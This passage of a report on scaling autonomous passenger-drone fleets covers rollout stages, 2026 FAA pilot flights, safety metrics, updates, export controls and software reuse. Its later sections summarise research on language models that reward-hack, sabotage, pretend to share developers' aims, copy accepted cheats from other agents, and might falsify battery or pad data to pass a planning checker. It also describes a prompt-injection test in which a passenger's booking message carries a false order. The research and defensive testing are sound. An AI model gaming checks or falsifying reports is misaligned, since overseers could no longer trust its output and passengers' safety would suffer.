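| Passengers on the same route, by day, 10 aircraft | The same aircraft and software have made 10,000 cargo flights without a serious incident | A passenger is hurt, or an aircraft lands with less than its minimum charge |
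| Passengers on several fixed routes, 50 aircraft | Six months of results match the predictions, and a vertiport-closure drill succeeds | Losses of separation reach twice the predicted rate, or an aircraft has no free pad within reach |
| The same routes, 500 aircraft | The regulator accepts the safety case, and the steps at 100 and 200 aircraft succeed | One cause affects several aircraft, or any earlier limit is broken |
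| Free routing | Simulations and cargo flights at the same density succeed | Traffic exceeds the tested density, or any earlier limit is broken |

Ten aircraft making 12 flights a day each would complete the cargo stage's 10,000 flights in less than three months. If none had a serious incident, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1 in 3,300 flights with 95% confidence. This is a weak result for a passenger service, but the operator should find any fault more common than that before it carries passengers. Cargo flights can't test slow boarding, illness or panic, so the operator also needs drills with volunteers on the ground.

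Dai and colleagues would give a system more autonomy only when each safety property has a measurable signal, an action fixed in advance and a named person responsible for escalating problems. The same rule suits a growing fleet. A stop should normally mean halting departures and letting aircraft in flight land as planned. Service could then restart at the previous stage while engineers investigate. The person who makes these decisions should not also be responsible for ticket sales.

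### What the US pilot programme flew in 2026

The United States is currently trying to open service gradually through the eVTOL Integration Pilot Program (eIPP), which pairs state and local governments with manufacturers and operators. In March 2026, the Department of Transportation and the FAA chose eight projects, which now cover 28 states. According to the FAA's *eIPP Announcement Fact Sheet*, the programme will last three years from the start of the first project. Aircraft can take part before they have a type certificate, but they must already be going through certification.

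| 2026 | Aircraft | Flight | Who was on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Beta CX300 electric aeroplanes | An animal organ, from Virginia to Maryland | Pilots |
| August | Electra EL2 hybrid-electric demonstrator | Between airports in Virginia, New Jersey and Pennsylvania | Pilot |
| Late August | Elroy Air Chaparral, hybrid-electric, vertical take-off | A week of cargo flights in Louisiana | Nobody |
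| During the year | Joby's automated Cessna Caravan | Coast-to-coast tour | Safety pilot |
| During the year | Reliable Robotics' automated Caravan | Albuquerque, with a remote pilot in California | Safety pilot |
| October | Joby S4 air taxi and Beta CX300 | Across Tampa Bay | Pilots |

The Chaparral flights were the programme's first without anyone on board. The aircraft carried medical supplies, spare parts and water from a working airport under air traffic control, and flew over houses on its route, according to The Next Web's *The FAA just let a pilotless cargo plane fly*. The FAA (2026) called the aircraft remotely piloted, while Elroy Air called the flights autonomous. It is unclear how much of the flying a person on the ground did.

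Joby told AIN that the safety pilot on its Caravan made no control inputs on the eastbound crossing. That is encouraging for the automation, but the flight was less demanding than one with an empty cockpit because the pilot could have stepped in. The Caravan and Beta's CX300 are also both conventional aeroplanes that need a runway.

Adding even one busy site can take years. Joby developed its procedures for flying to a vertiport at Orlando's international airport over two years of simulations with the FAA, NASA, the airport authority and local controllers, according to AIN's *Joby and Beta Kick Off Florida eIPP Flights* (2026). Beta had made 14 programme flights around Tampa and Orlando by the end of October. So few flights can expose awkward procedures, but they are almost useless for estimating accident rates or testing operations in dense traffic.

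The programme has broadly put cargo before passengers. Florida plans three phases covering cargo, passengers, automation and medical response, according to Fox Business' *Flying taxis could soon take flight as FAA green-lights tests*. Wisk will test its pilotless aircraft in the Texas project, according to Fortune (2026). But the Chaparral's cargo record would be weak evidence about Wisk's aircraft, which differs in design and software. Joby and Archer have both moved their first passenger flights to 2027, according to AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026).

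The FAA will use the results to improve its procedures and write rules. AVweb's *The eIPP Experiment Begins* points out that manufacturers will significantly influence the resulting standards. That makes it more important for the FAA to collect the same safety measurements from every project and publish them.

### Warning signs in service

Accidents are too rare to show in time that a service is getting more dangerous, so operators also need to count less serious events. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 losses of separation for every near-collision and 10 near-collisions for every collision. At one collision a decade, it would have about 19 losses of separation a week. If the weekly count doubled, the operator could see the change within a week or two.

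Fewer losses of separation do not always mean a lower risk of collision, because the share that end in a collision can change. If an update halves the number of losses of separation but makes each one three times as likely to end in a collision, the risk rises by half. As well as counting these events, the operator should therefore record how close the aircraft came and which safeguard finally kept them apart.

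| Signal | What a rise may mean | How an operator could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of separation | Traffic is too dense, or planning is poor | Reduce the distance that counts as a loss |
| Interventions by the safety monitor | The learned controller is meeting unfamiliar situations | Make the monitor step in later |
| Diversions | Pads or energy reserves are running short | Relabel diversions as planned changes of destination |
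| Requests to supervisors | The software is struggling, or the fleet is outgrowing its staff | Let requests expire and count only answered ones |
| Flights near the edge of the operating domain | Weather or traffic is drifting from tested conditions | Widen the stated limits without new tests |

Drift from tested conditions can be hard to see when every measurement is within its own limit. For example, a fleet may have flown in strong wind and in dense traffic but never in both at once. The operator should compare combinations of conditions with those in its tests, and reduce traffic when a combination is new.

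Even honest managers can distort these measures. If their bonuses depend on fewer diversions, they may press staff to continue flights that should divert. Regulators should set the definitions before each stage and receive the raw data so that they can recalculate the figures. They should also check any sudden improvement that follows a change in thresholds or reporting.

Airliners already send some of this evidence outside the company. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X issues an instruction to climb or descend, it broadcasts that instruction and information about the other aircraft. Katz and colleagues describe how regulators, operators and researchers collect these broadcasts to find problems. The results helped the developers of ACAS X greatly reduce unwanted alerts. Passenger drones could broadcast their monitors' interventions in the same way.

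Collecting data is useless if nobody acts on it, so an operator needs to decide in advance how many close calls will close a route. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near a Washington airport, the world's first mid-air collision involving a jet airliner in nine years. The NTSB later found that helicopters and airliners had already come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times near the same airport in a little over three years.

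### Releasing and reversing updates

A better program can still fail in situations that the old one handled safely. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues looked for such cases by running two collision-avoidance systems, ACAS X and the older TCAS, on the same simulated encounters, using an automated search that was rewarded when only one system failed. Out of 2,700 starting situations, they found 10 that led to a near-collision with ACAS X but not TCAS, and 22 that led to one with TCAS but not ACAS X. ACAS X was safer overall, but an average would not have revealed the 10 cases. An operator can use the same method to compare each software release with the previous one.

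The new program can then run on aircraft in service without controlling them, while engineers compare its decisions with those of the current program. They can then give it control of a few aircraft. In the example fleet, 50 aircraft would together fly about 274 hours a day. Within 11 days, they would have a 95% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 flight hours. For a fault that occurs once in a million hours, reaching the same chance would take 30 years, so a gradual release catches only fairly common faults.

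A new version of a fleet manager is hard to release gradually because one program assigns all the aircraft. The operator could start with one district on a quiet day, using pads and aircraft that the rest of the city does not need. The operator also has to make sure that aircraft run by the old and new versions fly safely together, because each version may rely on the other's aircraft to give way.

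Every aircraft should keep the previous software version on board so that staff can restore it on the ground. Reverting to earlier software fixed most aircraft in the A320 recall, but it can bring back an old fault, and it may fail if the vertiports have already switched to a new message format. The operator should practise reverting before each release.

Operators and regulators need to agree beforehand which changes require fresh approval. A new colour on the booking screen doesn't require it, and a daily obstacle map can follow an approved process with automatic checks. Retraining a learned controller creates a new model, even if its code stays the same, so the developer should repeat the tests and submit the results. Any change to the safety monitor, the backup or the operating domain should need approval before release. A series of small changes should also need approval before release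 if together they make the software very different from the version the regulator examined.

Strict approval can delay a repair. Katz and colleagues report that even small changes to TCAS require extensive analysis. A regulator could allow an urgent fix that only restricts the service, such as a lower wind limit, and review it afterwards. The operator must still check that the restriction does not force many aircraft to divert at once.

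### Grounding the fleet and investigating an incident

The operator's duty manager should be able to stop departures without asking anyone. The traffic management service can refuse new flight plans, and a vertiport can close its pads. The regulator, which in the United States is the FAA, can ground every aircraft of one type or suspend a single operator. A city can close the vertiports it owns, but it does not control the airspace.

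Under international rules, the country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft can take part. In the United States, the NTSB investigates civil accidents and can recommend a grounding but not order one. It is independent of the regulator, the FAA, which is useful because the regulator's approval may have contributed to the accident. In China, the CAAC generally both regulates and investigates, so publishing the evidence would be especially valuable there.

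A crash-resistant recorder on the aircraft would hold only part of what investigators need, because many of the decisions happen elsewhere. They also need:

- the fleet manager's commands and the information it had when it sent them
- the exact version of every program and trained model, so that they can replay its decisions
- messages from the traffic management service, vertiports and nearby aircraft
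- what supervisors saw, said and did
- maintenance records and recent software changes

All of these systems must use matching clocks, because an error of even one second could make a late warning look timely.

Storage is not a serious obstacle, since the example fleet would produce only about one terabyte a day if each aircraft recorded a kilobyte ten times a second. An independent organisation could hold a copy that the operator can't alter. An accident should automatically stop the deletion of older data. A near-collision or an unexplained switch to the backup should also stop it, so that investigators can study the failure before it kills anyone.

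Before flights resume, the regulator should know which aircraft could be affected by the suspected cause. If investigators have confirmed the cause, engineers can test the repair by replaying the incident with different wind, timing and traffic. If they have not, service should resume only under limits that would have prevented the incident under every remaining explanation.

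## Judging what the control software could do beyond transport

An operator that can direct 5,000 aircraft around a city has software that might also be useful for fighting fires, flying displays or supplying an army. Four questions about this are easy to confuse:

- Reuse: can the owner put the software to other work? Companies already do this with parts of their systems, so the main issue is cost.
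- Diversion: can someone else turn it to another purpose, by stealing the code, seizing control of aircraft or buying them under a false pretext? This depends on security and export controls.
- Generalisation: does a trained model work on tasks it was not trained for? Only tests can settle this.
- Unrelated abilities: does a general-purpose model used as fleet manager bring other skills with it? A large language model does, because it could write code and hold conversations before anyone connected it to an aircraft.

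A program that is easy to reuse may still have a narrow set of skills. An optimiser, for example, can be reused for other problems, but it can only solve the one someone gives it.

### What each component can carry over

The assignment software transfers most easily. In the earlier example with three aircraft and three trips, the solver minimised the total wait, and without the pad limit it chose A for trip 1, B for trip 2 and C for trip 3. Suppose the three trips are now three fires, and the first is growing so fast that each minute of delay there counts five times:

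5wᵢ₁ + wⱼ₂ + wₖ₃

Here i, j and k are the aircraft sent to fires 1, 2 and 3. The old assignment now has a weighted total of 5 × 2 + 2 + 2 = 14. Sending C to fire 1, B to fire 2 and A to fire 3 gives 5 × 1 + 2 + 5 = 12, the lowest total of the six possible assignments. Changing one number was enough to make a taxi dispatcher work as a fire dispatcher. The hard part is knowing that the fire is growing, which the solver can't determine.

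| Component | What transfers | What engineers must rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The solver, and limits on time, charge and capacity | The objective, the list of tasks and the data about them |
| Separation and formation | Keeping cooperating aircraft apart | Holding a shape, and avoiding aircraft that hide their position |
| Sensing | Cameras, lidar and position estimates | Recognition of anything other than pads and obstacles |
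| Dispatch | Sending routes, tracking charge and handing over control | New commands, and rules on who may give them |

Separation software alone is not enough for formation flight, because aircraft in formation must also stay close enough to hold a shape. Most of the policies tested in simulation also depend on every aircraft reporting its position accurately, which an opponent would not do.

Dispatch is the component to watch most closely. It can direct any aircraft that accepts its credentials, whatever the aircraft carries, so a stolen login to a working fleet would be more useful to an attacker than a copy of the optimiser. Anyone can build a similar optimiser from published methods, but few people could assemble 2,000 charged, airborne aircraft.

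### Firefighting, light shows and military work

EHang's firefighting aircraft, the EH216-EK, reuses the pilotless operation, redundancy and "cluster management" of the EH216 series, according to AviationPros, and adds a release system with 12 separately controlled channels. It can carry twelve 10 kg canisters of extinguishing agent or eight of 20 kg. Small monitoring drones transmit a fire's location and how it is spreading, EHang's dispatch platform generates a three-dimensional route, and the aircraft flies to the fire and drops the canisters.

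EHang's firefighting aircraft reuses the airframe and dispatch platform of its passenger model, but the fire monitoring and release systems are new. Flight control also needs new testing, because dropping a full load of 160 kg from an aircraft with a maximum take-off weight of 620 kg can make it about a quarter lighter while it flies in the rising hot air above a fire. EHang has assembled a first batch and flown a demonstration. This shows that the company can reuse an aircraft design, but it is weaker evidence about the fleet software, because the company's description does not specify how many aircraft the cluster management can coordinate or which decisions it makes.

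Delays to passenger service give EHang a reason to find other uses for its technology. 吴 reported that the company performed 22 light shows and delivered 520 formation drones in the second quarter of 2026, and that revenue from this business grew by more than 270% from a year earlier. EHang is also developing a cargo version of the EH216-S.

Light shows follow preset choreography, so they don't demonstrate that the drones could choose new tasks or respond to an opponent, even though they look like the most advanced form of fleet control. The Orlando accident suggests that such a system can work out very little on its own.

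Air-taxi makers are also looking for military customers. Archer says it is applying its aircraft technology to defence, according to Gulf News' *Air taxis*. It also bought Insitu, which makes reconnaissance drones. In 2025, Joby announced a partnership with the defence contractor L3Harris to develop a hybrid-electric military aircraft from its air taxi.

Military work can also produce software that a passenger fleet could use. In September 2026, Airbus's American defence business tested an uncrewed version of the UH-72 helicopter, which it is developing to carry supplies for the US Marines. Seapower Magazine's *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest Autonomous Flight Test* (2026) describes how people more than 20 km from the main team took control with a tablet, commanded several autonomous manoeuvres and handed the aircraft back. Supervisors of a passenger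 fleet need a similar handover to pass a troubled aircraft to a colleague. But the test involved one helicopter, and none of these programmes has shown a city fleet manager directing a military force.

### US export controls on swarming software

The United States controls exports through two lists. The State Department's Munitions List covers military items, and the Commerce Department's list covers most civil items that could have military uses. An exporter has to check the Munitions List first.

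One entry on the US Munitions List, Category VIII(h)(12), could apply to a passenger fleet. It covers flight-control and vehicle-management systems for uncrewed aircraft "with swarming capability" (eCFR). This means that the aircraft interact without human input to avoid collisions, fly in formation and adapt in real time to changes in the "operational/threat environment", or, if armed, coordinate targeting. Several neighbouring entries apply only to parts specially designed for military aircraft, but this one has no such limit.

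Passenger drones with distributed separation would avoid collisions without human input and adapt to a closed landing pad, which is arguably a change in the operational environment. It is less clear whether they "fly in formations", because aircraft in parallel lanes keep a regular spacing only as a result of following their own routes. A central fleet manager that sends each aircraft a separate plan seems further from the definition because the aircraft hardly interact, and a preset light show does not adapt at all. This is a reading of the text, not an official ruling. A company in doubt can ask the State Department to decide which list applies, and should do so before sharing code with a foreign partner, because the category also covers related technical data.

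The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) already contained this wording, so it is not a response to recent AI. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), a set of targeted revisions, did not change it. The State Department has separately revised the entry that covers electronic-warfare aircraft, so exporters should check the latest text of the whole category.

The category also includes developmental aircraft that the Defense Department pays for, unless the contract identifies them as being for both civil and military use. An air-taxi company that takes military money therefore has good reason to get both uses written into the contract, although this would not exempt software that another entry covers.

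Commerce, by contrast, has loosened its rules. In August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the department's export-control agency, raised the flight-time threshold for national-security controls from 30 minutes to 3 hours and removed those controls from the related software, but kept restrictions on military users and uses. In January, the bureau's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) had explained the first round of easing by noting that consumers can now cheaply buy capabilities that once gave a military advantage.

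An American-made aircraft with the example fleet's 25 minutes of endurance could now go to most countries without a Commerce licence, if the rules treat it as uncrewed when it carries passengers. But according to Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, short-endurance drones still face stricter controls if they carry certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation equipment, because a buyer could remove the equipment and use it elsewhere. Adding even one feature for a military customer that civil versions lack can also move an aircraft towards a stricter control-list entry. The law firm WSGR notes that the August rule does not affect drones on the Munitions List. So the aircraft could be exported without a Commerce licence while its swarming software needed a State Department licence.

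The State Department may control the export of a civil product because of what a buyer could do with it, as it has with underwater vehicles. Its 2025 export-control revisions cover large uncrewed submersibles that can operate alone for more than 24 hours or 70 nautical miles, because an owner could easily turn them into weapons after the sale. The controls apply even though scientists and oil companies use some of these vehicles. An exemption allows some civil work abroad, but not if the company transfers control or ownership to a foreign person. A similar rule for fleets would let a company run an air-taxi service in another country as long as it didn't hand over the software.

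Export controls leave large gaps. They do not stop an American company from reusing its software at home or a thief from copying it. EHang's exports from China depend mainly on Chinese law.

### What learned planners do on unfamiliar tasks

Researchers have tested learned planners on maps and team sizes absent from training. *PRIMAL* (Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues, 2019) trained simulated robots to reach goals on a grid without colliding, then used the same policy for teams of up to 1,024. The policy worked well on large, open maps but much less well where obstacles crowded the robots together. *MAPF-GPT* (Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues, 2024) trained a transformer to copy an expert planner, and the transformer could also solve problems on new maps.

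These planners generalised only within the task of moving robots to given places without collisions. That is useful for an operator opening a second city, though the planners were weaker in crowded spaces, much as aircraft policies failed to maintain separation in traffic denser than they were trained on. Generalising within this task gives no reason to expect a planner to start performing a different one. The policy for delivery drones over Dallas controls only speed, so even if it generalised perfectly, it could not choose a destination or write a message. A person could still reuse or divert those drones by giving them waypoints for another purpose.

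A policy can also stay competent in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) give the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a game character to collect a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the character often ran past it to the end, still jumping over obstacles skilfully. Going to the end had earned the same reward as going to the coin, so training did not distinguish between the two. Placing the coin at random in a small share of training levels reduced the problem.

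A landing policy could fail in the same way. If the booked pad was always the nearest lit pad in training, the aircraft might learn to land on the nearest lit pad, whoever had booked it. Developers can test for this by lighting a nearer pad and booking a farther one. The failure in the game came from a gap in the training data, not from any hidden ambition. The game result is several years old and came from small networks, so developers can't use it to estimate a modern controller's failure rate.

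### When narrow training changes a language model

A language model has a much wider range of outputs than the control software, so training it on one task can affect its behaviour on many others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The trained model gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class. What the model learned seems to have depended on why the code was insecure.

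MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found a similar effect with reward hacking, or earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat and trained it on real coding tasks where cheating earned high scores. As it learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage other work and to pretend to share its developers' aims. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks largely prevented the sabotage and pretence.

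An operator might train a language model on its dispatchers' records. If dispatchers had relabelled diversions as planned changes to protect their bonuses, the model would learn to get good figures by hiding problems, and it might do the same in tasks other than scheduling. Penalties may not correct this, because research from 2026 that Vaid cites found that models penalised only for their final actions could learn to conceal cheating in their written reasoning, and that this carried over to unseen tasks.

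The experiments used data with a particular flaw, and a small change of context removed much of the effect, so they do not show that training on flight schedules generally makes a model malicious. The findings also do not apply to an optimiser, which has no wider behaviour to change.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A large operator might run one language-model agent per district and let the agents read each other's plans. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied such groups in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Agents were instructed not to work around the tests, and to stop and report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

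In the main model, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94% of those who could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Rejecting cheats helped less than one would hope. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

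The habit of cheating also carried over to new work. On a second problem in the same conversation, where agents could not see teammates' work, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the difference was smaller, with rates of 39% and 32%. But in the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

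Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so an operator can't judge a model by its supplier.

For a fleet, the nearest equivalent to a faulty test is a plan that no agent can make valid, for example because more aircraft need pads than there are pads. An agent might pass the checker by entering a false battery reading or marking an occupied pad as free. If 20 district agents each had a 7% chance of doing this independently, the chance that at least one would is:

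1 − 0.93²⁰ = 77%

Once the checker had accepted that plan, the others could copy it. The operator can reduce the risk by having the checker read charge and pad status directly from the aircraft and vertiports, where the agents can't edit them, and by starting a fresh conversation for each planning period. Warnings need to arrive early. After a teammate's warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted. Vaid suggests removing rejected cheats from the shared record, though nobody has tested whether that stops the spread.

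The percentages should not be applied to aviation, because every task was a programming problem with a faulty test and the experimenters planted the first cheat in most of them. Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that used exploits other agents had suggested on a message board, but agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The experiments avoid that problem because the experimenters decided which agents saw a cheat.

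### Whether bounded software stays bounded

Researchers have long disagreed about whether AI systems built for narrow jobs will stay narrow. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that they can. He pictured advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a defined task and limited time and resources. A service can be extremely good at its task without having long-term aims, and people can combine many services to do a wide range of work without building one agent that does everything.

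Gwern Branwen (2016) argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition discourages limiting AI systems to giving advice. A system that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it, so a rival that lets its system act will be faster and cheaper. He added that agents learn better because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run.

Evidence from passenger drones supports both Drexler's view and Branwen's. EHang added firefighting by attaching new components to a dispatch platform, much as Drexler would expect, and certification also favors narrow systems. But supervisors could not check every take-off in a large fleet, so a company that insisted on human approval would lose to one that did not, as Branwen would predict. Archer's planned foundation model also supports Branwen's view.

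Removing human approval from an optimiser gives it more autonomy, but it still only outputs assignments and times. Replacing the optimiser with a general-purpose model widens what the system can do, even if a person approves every plan. Flight-control software will probably stay limited to narrow tasks for years because regulators require it. Operators will likely face more pressure to use general agents in their offices, where one model could answer passengers, handle disruptions and repair code. A flight-control certificate would not cover the model's connections to those office systems, and each new connection could look harmless when somebody added it.

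### Assessing a fleet manager

An assessment should begin by listing separately the software's abilities (what it can produce), its permissions (what other systems let it do), and its connections (the data and programs it can reach). A model that can write an intrusion program but has permission only to submit flight plans is a smaller risk than a weaker model with administrator access to every aircraft.

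Assessors then test the software outside its operating domain, remove any access the task does not need, and repeat the work after each change. The table shows how this applies to an optimiser and to a language model that passes requests to an optimiser.

| Step | Optimiser | Language-model manager |
|---|---|---|
| List abilities | Assigns aircraft, pads and times | Plans, writes code, persuades people, and has other skills from general training |
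| List permissions | Submits plans to a checker | Proposes constraints, with no direct commands to aircraft |
| List connections | Bookings, charge, pads and weather | The same, plus messages from passengers and staff |
| Test outside the domain | Missing data, doubled traffic, no possible plan | The same, plus false instructions, unrelated requests and a log with an accepted cheat |
| Remove access | Internet, and control of its own constraints | Internet, email, running code, and memory shared between districts |
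| Repeat | After a new objective, constraint or solver version | After a new model, further training, or a change of instructions or tools |

The most revealing test of the optimiser is a problem with no solution. If 700 aircraft need to land and there are places for 600, the program should report that no valid plan exists. Some optimisers use soft limits, which a plan can break in exchange for a penalty in its score. Such a program could put two aircraft on one pad because the penalty for doing so was smaller than the penalty for a delay. Assessors should list every soft limit and make it absolute if breaking it would be dangerous. They should also record what another user would need to repurpose the program. This is usually a new objective and a login, so protecting the login matters more than keeping the method secret.

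A language-model manager takes longer to assess because nobody has a complete list of its abilities. A casual test can miss a skill, so testers should give the model expert instructions and the tools an intruder might add. They should also try to mislead it, for example with a booking message in which a passenger claims that the operator has ordered pad 3 to be kept empty. The model should treat this as text from a passenger.

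Passing such tests is weak evidence that the model will never misbehave. After 300 tests without a forbidden action, the rule of three puts the rate below about 1%. If the model made one decision per flight, that would allow up to 80 forbidden actions an hour at the peak. Removing access gives firmer protection, because a model with no email connection can't send email, however capable it is. The model still needs some channels, such as explanations to supervisors. The operator can narrow these by having the model choose from fixed reasons and by showing the measured charge and pad status beside each reason.

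Using the software for a new purpose should trigger a new assessment even if the code stays the same. Fleet software approved for carrying passengers can also drop objects once someone connects it to a payload release system, and the people who approved it may never have considered that use. The city or regulator could list the permitted uses in the operator's approval and require notice before the software is connected to any new system.

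Suppliers may update a hosted language model without changing its name, so the operator should run a short set of tests, including unsolvable planning problems and false instructions, every day before the first departure. If the answers change without explanation, the operator can run flights with the optimiser alone until engineers find out why.
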